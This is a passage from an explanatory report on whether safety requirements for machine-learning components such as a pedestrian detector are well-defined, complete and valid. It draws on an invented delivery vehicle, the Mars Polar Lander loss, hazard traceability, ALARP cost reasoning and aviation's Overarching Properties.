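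The encounters also have to be independent. Suppose the team builds 300 scenes on its track and runs each 100 times. If the detector does nearly the same thing on every run of a scene, the 30,000 runs provide little more evidence than 300 independent trials, and 300 trials without a failure support a limit of only about 1 in 100.

### When the trials do not match the streets

The calculation says nothing about encounters unlike those in the test. Suppose a fifth of the vehicle's encounters in town happen after dark, and the detector reports late once in 100,000 encounters by day but once in 500 by night. Its true rate is 0.8 × 0.00001 + 0.2 × 0.002, or about 1 in 2,450, which is four times the limit. Three campaigns of 29,956 encounters would treat this detector very differently:

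| Share of test encounters at night | Late reports expected | Chance of a clean campaign |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 74% |
| 2% | 1.5 | 22% |
| 20%, as in town | 12 | Less than 1 in 100,000 |

A million daylight encounters would measure the daylight rate very precisely but provide no information about the rate at night. The team could instead test each condition separately, but showing the same limit for ten conditions would take almost 300,000 encounters.

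Engineers also have to know which conditions to separate. They can plan for darkness and rain because they know about them. For unfamiliar objects, they may add a component that raises an alarm when an image resembles nothing in the training data, and estimate its accuracy using objects held back from training. The National Academies point out that this estimate assumes the held-back objects represent future surprises, which nobody can test before deployment.

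### Training data as a specification

For an ordinary program, engineers write down what the software should do and then write code that does it. Nobody can write down what a person looks like in an image, so the makers of a detector collect labelled examples, and a training process adjusts the detector's weights to fit them. The National Academies therefore describe a learned component's training examples as its specification. They add that this specification will always be incomplete, because nobody can collect every possible input, and that safety depends on the component behaving sensibly on inputs that fall between the examples. Bloomfield and colleagues similarly compare the training examples to a design model from which a tool generates code.

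The detector thus has two specifications, the written requirement R1 and the labelled training pictures, and the two can disagree. If the people who labelled the pictures skipped wheelchair users, the detector will learn a narrower meaning of "pedestrian" than R1 uses. Testers will notice only if their encounters include wheelchair users and their own labels do not repeat the mistake. One of Habibullah and colleagues' interviewees described annotators who could not agree which lane a vehicle was in during a lane change. Another suspected that labels from rainy nights were less accurate than daytime ones. Interviewees could often work out how accurate the whole system had to be, but found it much harder to say how precise the labels had to be.

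Bloomfield and colleagues apply the quality criteria to the data as well. Unambiguous data has correct labels, such as a box that encloses the whole car. Consistent data labels similar objects in the same way, and up-to-date data includes new kinds of object as they appear. They add the criterion that the data be representative, which does not require real-life proportions, since a training set may need extra examples of rare events. But if a team stages extra falls in the road for testing, it has to weight them down to their real-life frequency before it calculates the rate for R1.

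Traceability suffers most, because engineers can trace R1 to the training data or to the network as a whole, but not to the particular weights that make the detector report a person at 8 m. In an ordinary program, someone who changes the code for counting parcels can show that the code for braking is untouched. But retraining can change weights throughout the network, so a fix for wheelchair users might make the detector miss more children. The cautious response is to repeat the whole campaign after each retraining. At 300 vehicle-days per campaign, monthly updates would occupy ten vehicles full-time.

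Some practitioners no longer try to set requirements in advance. One told Habibullah and colleagues that it would be "impossible to capture the behavior of autonomous vehicle with requirements", and that the team had to learn from testing how the vehicle should behave. Testing is a good way to discover situations the team forgot, but setting limits from the results is risky. If the detector reports at 6 m and the team rewrites R1 to match, C2 becomes true even though SC1 does not hold.

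### Human eyesight as the standard

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) bases its requirements on human performance, so it doesn't have to describe objects in words. If people can still recognise a car in a picture with frost on it, the software should be able to as well.

They measured the frost with an image-quality formula that estimates how much visual information survives. The score runs from 0 for no loss to 1 for total loss. About 2,000 online participants saw pictures for a fifth of a second each and chose "car" or "not car". The experiment covered eight alterations, including frost, blur and noise, with 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures for each. Five participants judged each picture, for a total of 80,000 answers.

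For frost, people's accuracy fell measurably at a score of 0.84. The requirement is therefore that, up to 0.84, a model must be at least as accurate on frosted pictures as on the originals. A companion requirement is that the model's answers must stay stable up to 0.91. Engineers can check this second requirement without correct labels because it compares the model only with itself.

None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. The shortfalls were often small. ResNet50, a widely used model, correctly classified 99.57% of the original pictures and 99.07% of the frosted ones. The requirements were also stricter for models than for people, because the threshold marks the point where the data show that people got worse, while a model passes only if the data show that it did not.

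In another respect, the accuracy requirement is too lenient. It forbids only a drop in accuracy, so a model that is equally bad with and without frost can pass. In the paper's example, a model that gets one picture in three right both before and after a change in brightness satisfies the requirement. A detector would still need an absolute limit like the one in R1. The thresholds don't transfer well either. For small, low-resolution pictures, the frost threshold was 0.61 instead of 0.84. The delivery company would have to repeat the experiment with pedestrians and its own camera, and would still have to argue that seeing as well as a person does at a glance is safe enough.

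*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a later and larger study from the same group, compared 21 networks with 7,718 participants on 14 image alterations. No network matched human accuracy over the whole range from intact to unrecognisable images, although the best three beat people on images almost completely obscured by Gaussian noise. The choice of test images also mattered, because for Gaussian blur a standard benchmark covered 56% of the range of visual change, while the new test set covered 97%.

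Shen and colleagues found that people coped about equally well with four kinds of visual noise, while networks under heavy noise did better with one kind than with another. A requirement that mentions only "noise in the image" may therefore seem clear to readers but cover conditions that a network handles differently.

### Doubts about this condition, and the replies

Bloomfield and colleagues held a workshop with outside experts to find defeaters for their requirements argument. Of the 18 they list, 11 are reasons to doubt that the requirements are well-defined. The main ones appear below, with invented examples from the delivery vehicle.

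| Reason for doubt | Suggested reply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers cannot trace a requirement to parts of a learned component. | Test more, and test again after each change. | Repeat the campaign after retraining. |
| It is hard to divide requirements between learned and conventional components. | Add a monitor, and assume cautious figures for the learned component. | A simple distance sensor triggers the brakes if the detector stays silent. |
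| It is hard to derive test cases from the requirements, especially for simulation. | Review the cases, add more, and test at several levels. | Agree what an encounter is before building the simulator. |
| The requirements overlook effects of the test itself, such as sampling and rounding. | Have qualified people compare the requirements with the test set-up. | A log that rounds to whole metres records 7.6 m as 8 m. |
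| Requirements at different levels may not agree. | Review them in detail with a broad range of specialists. | The vehicle's rules mention children, but the detector's do not. |
| The numbers may be wrong or misread. | Use cautious figures, and ask machine-learning specialists to translate performance into risk. | Someone reads a confidence score of 0.99 as a failure rate of 1 in 100. |

The other doubts concern contracts, certification, long-term maintenance, a shortage of expertise, and familiar problems of requirements engineering that machine learning makes worse.

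The monitor is the strongest of these replies because it changes the vehicle and can prevent a collision even if the doubt about the detector was justified. Extra tests help only as far as they represent the streets. The value of a review depends on the reviewers, and Bloomfield and colleagues admit that doubts about the panel can add another layer to the argument.

A review is more convincing if the reviewers work separately. The National Academies recommend that several teams develop the requirements independently, and treat good agreement between them as a sign that the requirements are right. The company could catch many ambiguities in R1 with less effort by giving the full text and the same hundred recordings to two people who have never met the engineers, and asking each to count the late reports. If the counts differ, the recordings they disagree about will show which words need more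 work.

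## Complete requirements: what completeness is measured against

Those two people could agree on every late report in the hundred recordings and still overlook a serious omission. R1 covers people in front of the front bumper, but the delivery vehicle sometimes has to back out of a dead-end street, and no requirement covers a child standing behind it. The set is therefore incomplete, even if every requirement in it is clear.

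It is hard to show that nothing is missing from a set of requirements. Leveson (2000), in *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems*, considers absolute completeness probably unattainable for most specifications, since "the only truly complete specification of something would be the thing itself". She instead calls a specification sufficiently complete if it separates the systems people want from those they don't, with respect to the properties they care about. For safety, engineers can take those properties from a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways the system could cause harm. Completeness is then always relative to a list of properties, so a claim of completeness means little unless the reader knows what is on the list.

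Safety cases sometimes omit the list against which completeness is measured. *Requirements for the SIF have been derived from the system level requirements*, a published argument for a collision-avoidance function, includes the claim that the function's requirements are "complete, unambiguous", but doesn't specify what to compare them with. The most likely standard is the system-level requirements mentioned in the title. If so, the claim of completeness could be true even if the function's requirements omit something that the system-level requirements also omit.

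### Hazards, laws and other principles

Bloomfield and colleagues compare the requirements with three lists. The first contains the hazards identified in the system's safety analysis. The second contains the safety laws, policies and standards that apply to the system. The third contains laws and principles that are not about safety but can affect it, such as data protection, fairness and environmental rules. They argue that considering all three lists is necessary and sufficient to support a claim of completeness.

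The hazard list has to cover the system's whole life, including maintenance and disposal. A technician who kneels in front of the delivery vehicle to clean its lens faces a hazard that pedestrians in town do not. Slow changes are also easy to forget. If the camera's bracket loosens over a winter, the detector may place people half a metre from where they are.

For laws and standards, engineers keep a compliance matrix, which lists each obligation beside the evidence that the system meets it or a justification for not meeting it. The matrix works well for an established technology. When Bloomfield and colleagues wrote in 2021, there were few standards for autonomous systems that use machine learning, and those that existed had hardly been tested in practice. So a team could comply with every document on its list without knowing whether the list covered everything it should.

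The third list matters because other obligations can conflict with safety. A privacy rule might require the delivery company to delete its street recordings after a month, even though the engineers need them to retrain the detector. Bloomfield and colleagues mention a possible waiver that would let a developer train on personal data to make the system safer. Someone has to decide whether to grant it, and the people in the recordings may not agree that safety should override their privacy.

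### A traceability matrix

The usual evidence for the hazard list is a traceability matrix, a table that connects each known hazard to the requirements meant to control it. Here is an invented one for the delivery vehicle, covering R1 and three companion requirements:

| Hazard | R1: people ahead | R2: cyclists | R3: false alarms | R4: dirty lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1. The vehicle hits a person in front of it. | ✓ | | | ✓ |
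| H2. The vehicle hits a cyclist. | | ✓ | | ✓ |
| H3. The vehicle brakes for nothing, and a car runs into it from behind. | | | ✓ | |
| H4. The vehicle reverses into a person. | | | | |

The engineers read the table row by row and find that the row for H4 is empty. They have identified the hazard but have required nothing to control it. They might add a requirement for a rear sensor, or prohibit reversing and plan routes without dead ends.

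The engineers should also read down the columns. A requirement with no tick may be unnecessary, or it may control a hazard that somebody had in mind but never wrote down. If the column for "the vehicle must sound a chime before moving off" had no ticks, the engineers should ask who wanted the chime, and they might learn that a blind resident had complained.

A tick shows only that a requirement is relevant to a hazard. R1 has a tick for H1, but it does not protect a person who steps out from behind a parked van 4 m away. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore also ask for a justification that each hazard needs no further requirements. In practice, this justification is harder to produce than the ticks because it takes a specialist who knows how the accident would happen.

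### Three kinds of gap

If nobody had thought of reversing, the table would have no H4. The matrix would then look complete, because each of the three remaining rows has a tick, and coverage would rise from 75% (three of four hazards) to 100%. A less thorough team would get a better score, so a coverage figure is only as reliable as the hazard search behind it.

The point holds for more formal analyses too. In *Deriving Safety Contracts to Support Architecture Design of Safety Critical Systems*, Sljivo, Jaradat and colleagues analysed an aircraft braking system that must respond to the pedals within 10 ms. They started from a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to its possible causes, and derived limits of 4 ms for the hydraulics, 4 ms for the control unit, 0.1 ms for communication and 1 ms for the emergency mode, which add up to 9.1 ms. But the timings also depended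 on the processor platform and the compiler, which the fault tree omitted, so they added both by hand. They conclude that completeness can be judged only against a clearly identified reference point, and that a failure analysis used as that reference point may itself be incomplete.

A written list can even make omissions harder to notice. Leveson describes experiments in which people given an incomplete representation of a problem did worse than people given none. In one experiment, which used fault trees, both experts and novices failed to use information that the diagrams left out, although the experts presumably knew it. The experimenter, Fischhoff, called this effect "out of sight, out of mind". A team that wants to find missing hazards should probably ask some reviewers to write their own lists before they see the official one.

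Structured methods also help. In a hazard and operability study (Hazop), a group applies a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "late" and "reverse", to each function of the system. Applying "reverse" to "the vehicle drives along the street" would have produced H4 within minutes. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that completeness is hard to demonstrate for this kind of analysis, and ask the team to show that it has used all reasonable means.

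A requirement can also get lost between levels. Suppose the vehicle's requirements do include "must not reverse into a person", but the detector team and the parking-sensor team each assume the other will handle it. A matrix from hazards to vehicle requirements has a tick for H4, and each component meets all the requirements its team received. The gap shows up only if someone tries to trace every vehicle requirement to a component that implements it.

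The detector team is badly placed to notice such a gap. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for building the safety case of a learned component. Its argument starts from the explicit assumption that the safety requirements given to the component are correct, and the safety case for the whole system has to justify that assumption. This division of labour is sensible only if the people responsible for the whole system provide that justification.

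### Looking for gaps inside the specification

A reader can spot some omissions without a list of hazards. If a specification gives the brake controller instructions for a person at 5 m and a person at 15 m but none for a message that never arrives, a reader can see that an instruction is missing without knowing anything about the town.

Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues (1991), in *Software requirements analysis for real-time process-control systems*, defined a set of criteria for finding such holes. There were 26 of them, according to Leveson, and by 2000 she and her colleagues had extended the set to about 60. The criteria treat the software as a state machine, which is always in one of a finite number of states and moves between them when certain inputs arrive. Two of the rules are easy to state:

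- In every state, the conditions for leaving or staying must together cover every possible input.
- In every state, the software must have a defined response when no input arrives for a given time.

In logical terms, the first rule requires the conditions, joined by "or", to form a tautology, meaning a statement that is true whatever the input. Suppose the controller receives the distance d to the nearest person in metres, and its specification has two conditions:

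(d < 8 → brake), (d > 8 → continue).

Joining the conditions with "or" gives d < 8 ∨ d > 8, which is false when d is exactly 8. The programmer will have to guess what should happen in that case. Changing the second condition to d ≥ 8 makes the combined condition true for every number.

It does not cover missing readings, however. If the camera's cable comes loose, d has no value and neither condition applies. The second rule requires the engineers to choose a timeout, after which the vehicle brakes anyway. R1 leaves about 1.3 m to spare, which the vehicle covers in about 0.27 s at 5 m/s, so the timeout must be shorter than that. If the timeout is 0.2 s and the camera fails just before it would have reported a person at 8 m, the vehicle stops with about 0.3 m to spare.

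*Checklist for Safety Critical Systems* presents the criteria as 16 questions, translated into plain English by Robyn Lutz, a software engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). Engineers have to ask, for example, whether the specification covers out-of-range values, inputs that arrive when they shouldn't, and data that is too old to use. If a message reaches the delivery vehicle's brakes a second late, it describes the scene from when the vehicle was 5 m further back. Engineers also have to ask whether the software uses all the data that the sensors send. If the vehicle had a rear camera and nobody had specified what the software should do with its pictures, this question could have led the team to H4.

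None of the questions about inputs would reveal a missing rear camera. Jaffe and colleagues deliberately restricted their criteria to the description of the computer's behaviour. A specification can define a response to every message from a forward camera without covering the space behind the vehicle. Leveson adds that the rules about covering every input do not guarantee that engineers have specified all their assumptions about the environment or a response to every condition it can produce.

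A defined response can also be the wrong one. For example, "If no message arrives for 0.2 s, continue at full speed" satisfies the rule about silence. Engineers would catch this error by checking whether every path out of a hazardous state leads to a low-risk state, which is one of the questions on the checklist. But that question begins "If a hazards analysis has been done", so they still need the external list.

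The evidence for the criteria is favourable but limited. Leveson reports that validation on American and Japanese spacecraft supported their usefulness for detecting commonly omitted information, and that engineers have used them on radar systems and a space station module. The engineers told her that the criteria helped them find important flaws but were difficult to apply as a checklist. She does not report what share of omissions the criteria catch.

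### Mars Polar Lander

On 3 December 1999, NASA's Mars Polar Lander turned to enter the Martian atmosphere, and its radio signal stopped as expected but never resumed. In *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, Casani (2000) reported that the JPL review board he chaired had found compelling evidence that the lander shut down its descent engines too early. The lander sent no data during its descent, so the board had to rely on ground tests and analysis, and could not rule out six other explanations.

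Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown. The software was to turn the engines off when a sensor reported touchdown in two consecutive readings. But the legs unfolded while the lander was still hanging from its parachute, and the jolt could produce the same signal. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine that reprinted parts of the board's analysis, lists false signals of 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds from one test on a similar lander, and 16, 12 and 25 milliseconds from another. Any signal longer than 10 milliseconds could span two consecutive readings, so five of the six were long enough.

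Under the system requirements, the computer had to start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere, to keep the processor's workload constant. As a safeguard, it was not to use the readings until the lander was 12 m above the surface (40 m in the final design). The software requirements also called for reading the sensors throughout the descent and switching on touchdown detection later, but they did not prohibit the software from using a signal it had stored before that point. According to Dr. Dobb's, the engineers understood the false signals and required the software to ignore them, but the requirement was not specific.

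The software probably recorded a touchdown as the legs unfolded, and it never cleared the record. When it switched on touchdown detection at 40 m, it read that record and cut the engines. The lander was descending at about 13 m/s. With no thrust and Martian gravity of 3.7 m/s², it would have reached the ground at √(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40), or about 22 m/s, instead of the 2.4 m/s its designers had planned for.

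Specialists had identified this hazard before the landing. JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss* recounts that, after losing another Mars spacecraft in September 1999, the laboratory asked more than 50 senior specialists to draw up a fault tree for the lander's descent. They listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible failure. The contractor, Lockheed Martin, described how it had designed and tested the software, and the specialists were left with no concerns. A system-level traceability matrix would have had a ticked row for this hazard, even though the detail that mattered was missing one level down.

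Testing could still have exposed the fault. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) records that neither the software requirements nor the test plans called for verifying that the software was immune to brief false signals. Engineers commonly write tests from requirements, so tests often miss what the requirements omit. The board also found that nobody had tested the touchdown software with the lander in its flight configuration.

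The criteria of Jaffe and colleagues were eight years old by then, and two questions on the checklist come close to describing the fault. One is whether the specification defines a response to an input that arrives when it shouldn't, such as a touchdown signal while the lander is still hanging under its parachute. The other is whether input received before startup can influence the software once it starts. The relevance of these questions is easier to see after the accident than before it, when a team with little time would have had many others to check. JPL reports that much of the contractor's development staff worked 60 hours a week for long periods, that a single person covered many key technical areas, and that communication between groups broke down.

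The official accounts differ on where the fault lay. Casani told Congress that the programmers had not properly implemented the software that was meant to ignore early signals. The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team (2000), which reviewed the wider programme for NASA, blamed inadequate software design and system testing. Both accounts are compatible with a missing requirement, because a good programmer might have cleared the old record without being told to, and a good test might have caught it. But whichever account is right, a safety case that relied on the software meeting its written requirements would not have shown that the lander was safe, because the software could meet those requirements and still destroy it.

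### How often requirements are to blame

Leveson writes that accidents involving computers usually result from incomplete or otherwise flawed requirements and not from coding errors. The best-known figures come from HSE's *Out of Control* (2003), first published in 1995, which examined 34 incidents involving industrial control systems and assigned each a primary cause:

| Primary cause | Incidents | Share |
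|---|---|---|
| Specification | 15 | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 7 | 21% |
| Design and implementation | 5 | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 5 | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 2 | 6% |

The 44% that engineers often quote is imprecise. Even if the 34 incidents were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 29% to 61%. They were not, and HSE itself warned against generalising from so few cases. The category also covers more than incompleteness, since a specification can be wrong without leaving anything out.

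Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems*, examined a larger set of data, 387 software errors that engineers had found while integrating and testing two spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. The errors that could have endangered a spacecraft, unlike the others, arose most often from differences between the documented requirements and those the system needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software interacted with the rest of the system. Her findings concern errors caught before launch on two projects managed by the same laboratory, so they do not measure the share of accidents that flawed requirements cause.

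Both studies also depend on an analyst's judgement about what counts as the cause. After an accident, an analyst can nearly always think of a requirement that would have prevented it. The loss of Mars Polar Lander could go under "specification", "design" or "testing", depending on which official account the analyst follows. The two studies agree well enough to justify putting considerable effort into requirements, but the delivery company couldn't use either figure to work out how likely its own set is to have a gap. Both studies also predate the use of learned components in such systems.

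### The semantic gap

The lander had a narrow job, and its engineers could in principle have listed every input its software would receive. A town centre, with its traffic, is much harder to describe. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states. It traces the gap to three sources: the complexity and unpredictability of the environment, the complexity and unpredictability of the system itself, and the transfer of decisions from people to the machine.

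The last of these is easy to underestimate. A company can tell a human van driver to deliver the parcels and not hurt anyone, and the driver will know from common sense not to drive through a funeral procession or over a fallen power cable. When an automated system replaces the driver, somebody has to put that knowledge into requirements or training data, and most of it has never been written down. A longer list of hazards covers more of what the company intends, but nobody can show that it covers all of it.

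Developers have several ways to respond, and all of them leave some of the gap open.

The company can restrict where and how the system operates until the engineers have a manageable list of situations to consider. For example, a vehicle might drive only on six named streets, in daylight, and never reverse. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend strictly defining where the system may operate and revisiting the hazard analysis before it moves anywhere new. The restriction itself has to become a requirement, and something has to enforce it. A vehicle that may not reverse will eventually meet a lorry in a narrow street, and the engineers have to decide what it does then.

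**Staged deployment.** The company can start with a few vehicles and add more as its confidence grows. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest this where hazards or standards are uncertain, but note that the developer would have to show that the higher risk in the early period was acceptable. How much the company learns depends on how common the missing hazard is. Ten vehicles that each have 100 encounters a day would have 30,000 encounters in 30 days. If an unlisted hazard arises once in 5,000 encounters, it has a 99.8% chance of appearing at least once in that time. If it arises once in a million, the chance is 3%. The trial would then probably end without revealing the hazard, and a later fleet of 100 vehicles would meet it about once every 100 days.

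**Simulation.** A simulator can run millions of encounters without endangering anyone, and it can combine known conditions in ways nobody had thought of, such as low sun, a wet road and a child on a scooter. Bloomfield and colleagues propose using simulation to find accident sequences that people have missed, but they also list unreliable simulation tools among the reasons to doubt a hazard analysis. A simulator contains only what its makers put into it, so if they leave out dead ends, the simulated vehicle may never have to reverse.

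**Monitoring in service.** After deployment, incident reports can reveal hazards missing from the list, and the team can add a row to the matrix for each. Bloomfield and colleagues want the requirements to include enough logging to support an accident investigation. Monitoring is the only one of these measures that observes the real town for as long as the vehicle operates there, but someone may be injured before a hazard is discovered. It also depends on what the vehicle records. If the vehicle had only a forward camera, the log would not show a child jumping clear as it backed up, and the company would find out only if a parent complained.

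## Valid requirements: what it means to demand the right things

Requirements are valid if they demand the right things, so that meeting them makes the risk acceptable. A requirement can address a hazard and still demand too little. If R1 specified 5 m instead of 8 m, the traceability matrix would still mark the hazard of hitting a person in front (H1) as covered, and testers could check the requirement just as easily. But a vehicle whose detector only just met it would travel 2.5 m before it began to brake, and would hit the person at √(5² − 2 × 3 × 2.5), or about 3.2 m/s.

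### Two meanings of "validity"

Bloomfield and colleagues use "validity" in two senses. When they introduce the pattern that links a property to a set of requirements, they call validity the key attribute and explain it as showing that the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid. This broad sense includes validity in the narrow sense as one of its three conditions. It amounts to the side claim SC1, that meeting the requirements is enough for safety. "Sufficient" is a better word for the broad sense because it leaves "valid" free for the narrow one.

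In the narrow sense, which appears later in the discussion of each condition, requirements are valid if they reduce the risk of deploying and operating the system to a level that is both tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The two senses are easy to confuse in a review. If a team reports that its requirements are "valid" because the risk of hitting pedestrians is tolerable, a duty holder might assume that somebody has also checked them for ambiguities and gaps.

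Logical validity is different again, because it belongs to arguments. If R1 said 5 m, the step from C2 and SC1 to C1 would still be logically valid, but SC1 would be false. As Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, explains, someone who accepts "A implies B" and also accepts A has to accept B, whatever A and B mean. Logic therefore can't tell the team whether 5 m is the right distance. (Construct validity, which matters in AI testing, is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure.)

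### Is the risk tolerable?

To show that a risk is tolerable, the team needs a stated limit to compare it with. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend separate limits for people who are involved with the system and people who are not. The technicians who clean the delivery vehicle's lens count as involved, because they work with the vehicle and the company can train them. Pedestrians are not involved, and they face different risks.

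The usual evidence is a risk matrix, a grid that combines the likelihood and severity of a harmful event and marks which combinations are tolerable. The team places each hazard on the grid before and after adding controls. This is harder with a learned component, because someone has to convert its performance on test data into a likelihood of harm, and only some of its errors are dangerous. For example, a report at 7.5 m breaches R1, but the vehicle still stops in time.

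For R1, the missing figure is the share of late reports that end in a serious injury. Suppose again that the authorities tolerate at most one serious injury in 10 million encounters. R1 allows one late report in 10,000 encounters, so it meets the limit only if at most 1 in 1,000 late reports leads to a serious injury:

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000.

If accident records for slow vehicles show that the share is 1 in 2,000, the risk is one serious injury in 20 million encounters, which is half the limit. If the share is 1 in 500, the risk is one in 5 million, or twice the limit, and R1 is invalid however well the detector performs in its tests. Testing the detector cannot measure this share, because it depends on how fast the vehicle is moving when it hits someone and how frail that person is.

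### Is the risk as low as reasonably practicable?

A tolerable risk may still be higher than it needs to be, so Bloomfield and colleagues also ask the team to show that it has identified the possible controls and adopted the practicable ones. They prefer controls built into the design, but also accept operating limits and measures that make an accident less severe. For the delivery vehicle, these might be a second camera, a ban on driving past the school when pupils are leaving, and a soft bumper. Operating controls are harder to find for a vehicle without a driver, since nobody on board can take over.

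This invented example compares two design controls for a fleet of 100 vehicles, each of which meets 100 pedestrians a day. At one serious injury per 20 million encounters, the fleet would cause about 0.91 serious injuries in five years. Suppose preventing one is worth £250,000. A second camera costs £300 per vehicle and halves late reports, which in turn halves injuries. A distance sensor costs £2,000 per vehicle and prevents 80% of the remaining injuries.

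| | Second camera | Distance sensor, added after the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Cost for the fleet | £30,000 | £200,000 |
| Serious injuries prevented in five years | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Value of preventing them | £114,000 | £91,000 |
| Cost divided by value | 0.26 | 2.2 |

The company has to fit the camera, which costs about a quarter of what it is worth. The sensor costs 2.2 times what it is worth, but ALARP still requires it unless that cost is grossly disproportionate. "Grossly disproportionate" has no fixed ratio, though the company would struggle to argue that a ratio of 2.2 qualifies.

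The order in which controls are compared also matters. Without the second camera, the sensor would prevent 0.73 injuries, worth about £183,000, and its ratio would be only 1.1. A company that wanted to avoid buying sensors could fit the cheap camera first and then present the sensor as poor value. Reviewers can guard against this by comparing combinations of controls as well as single ones.

The camera affects R1 too. If £300 per vehicle can halve the late reports, a limit of 1 in 10,000 is tolerable but not ALARP, and the engineers should tighten it to 1 in 20,000. They would then need about 60,000 clean encounters to support the claim instead of 30,000, which means another 300 days of testing for one vehicle. Bloomfield and colleagues include verification in the costs to weigh, so the comparison should include the cost of this extra testing. If nobody can find practicable controls for a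 learned component, their suggestions include adding a monitor, limiting deployment, and not deploying the system at all if nobody can show that the risk is tolerable and ALARP.

### What other engineers mean by validation

Many engineers use "validation" to mean a check on a finished system. *Validation (glossary)* in SEBoK, an online reference for systems engineers, quotes the quality standard ISO 9000, which defines validation as confirming with objective evidence that the requirements for a specific intended use have been fulfilled. It also quotes a shorter version from another standard: "The right system was built." The delivery company could validate its vehicle in this sense by running a trial in the town. But it can check the 8 m in R1 on paper, before anyone has built a detector. The ISO/IEC/IEEE standard on requirements engineering has separate sections on requirements work during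 verification and during validation.

Other definitions apply to the requirements themselves. The US Department of Energy's glossary entry *Verification and Validation* defines both activities together, beginning with determining whether the requirements are "complete and correct". NASA's software engineering handbook adds two criteria, clarity and consistency.

Aviation engineers usually describe valid requirements as correct and complete. The industry's current guidelines, SAE's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), recommend validating the requirements as well as verifying the design. Carson (2018), an engineer at Boeing, traces the phrase "correct and complete" to the previous edition, ARP4754A. Fulton and Vandermolen write in *Validation* that DO-254, the guidance for electronic hardware on aircraft, calls for validating only derived requirements,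 which come from design decisions rather than from refining a higher-level requirement. The brake controller's 0.2 s timeout would be a derived requirement, since it exists only because the engineers chose to connect the camera and the brakes by messages.

These definitions cover different combinations of the three conditions:

| Usage | Well-defined | Complete | Valid (narrow sense) |
|---|---|---|---|
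| Bloomfield and colleagues, broad "validity" | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Bloomfield and colleagues, narrow "validity" | | | ✓ |
| NASA, requirements validation | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| DOE and aviation, "correct and complete" | | ✓ | ✓ |

The ticks in the last column are approximate, because "correct" usually means correct with respect to somebody's stated needs, which may or may not include an acceptable level of risk.

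Practitioners don't always need to separate an incomplete requirement from an incorrect one. In *Safety Issues and Shortcomings With Requirements Definition, Validation, and Verification Processes*, DeSalvo and Fogarty (2016) studied requirements problems in aircraft electronics for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), using eight real scenarios and questionnaires sent to specialists. One of the four main root causes they identified was "incomplete, incorrect, or missing requirements", and another was the incorrect implementation of correct requirements.

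The separation between requirements and implementation seems to matter more. In *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2017) reports that nobody had traced an aircraft accident or serious incident to a flaw in software development, although flawed requirements had contributed to some. Aircraft makers were evidently very good at building software that met its requirements, but that did not protect them when the requirements were wrong.

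### Overarching Properties

The same concern led to an attempt to restate the whole basis for approving aircraft equipment. It began at an FAA workshop in 2015 and produced three "Overarching Properties", which are meant to be enough to justify approving any system, software or electronic hardware for use on an aircraft. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, explains them:

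- **Intent:** the defined intended behaviour captures the desired behaviour accurately and leaves nothing out.
- **Correctness:** the product does what its defined intended behaviour specifies, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the defined intended behaviour does not call for has no unacceptable impact.

The desired behaviour is what the stakeholders need, including whatever the safety assessment and the regulations require. The defined intended behaviour is the written record of those needs, typically a set of requirements. Intent therefore combines completeness with something close to validity. Correctness corresponds to C2, the claim that the detector meets its requirements.

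The working group avoided the words "requirements", "validation" and "verification" because, as Holloway explains, people tend to ignore an explicit definition when they think they already know the word. "Validity" has two meanings in the safety case templates, which suggests that this precaution was sensible.

Holloway explains the logic with an imaginary oracle called Quinn, who is never wrong. If Quinn confirms that a product has all three properties, an official can approve it without knowing how anyone built it. If Quinn denies one of them, the product may still be suitable, but the official should not approve it without more information. Holloway considers all three necessary for approval, with a possible exception for products that cannot affect safety. The three together are also assumed to be sufficient, as SC1 claims for the detector's requirements, but Holloway acknowledges that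 nobody has conclusively demonstrated this assumption.

Innocuity concerns a danger that is easy to miss in the three conditions. Suppose the delivery company buys a detector designed for another vehicle, and it flashes a bright light at night to improve its pictures. The detector meets R1 and all its companion requirements, but the light dazzles cyclists. SC1 is a claim about any detector that meets the requirements, so this detector makes it false. The engineers have to add a requirement that rules out harmful extra functions, or review every function they didn't ask for.

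Intent does not ensure that the stakeholders' needs are themselves correct. Developers must state the assumption that stakeholders know enough to express what they need, but they do not have to justify it, and the safety assessment falls outside the three properties. If the safety assessors themselves had worked out 5 m and the engineers had copied the figure faithfully, the written record would match the desired behaviour. The product could then possess Intent and still run into people. Only a better safety assessment would detect the mistake, because a review for Intent checks whether the needs were recorded correctly.

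Engineers have also applied the properties to learned components. In *From Skepticism to Understanding*, Daw and Holloway describe a neural network that estimates the health of a battery in an aircraft's power supply. Its assessors could show Innocuity, but they could not fully show Intent or Correctness because they could not establish that the data was representative. A component can therefore be shown to be harmless without being shown to do its job. Showing only that it is harmless is more useful for a battery monitor than for a pedestrian detector.

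### Breaking one condition at a time

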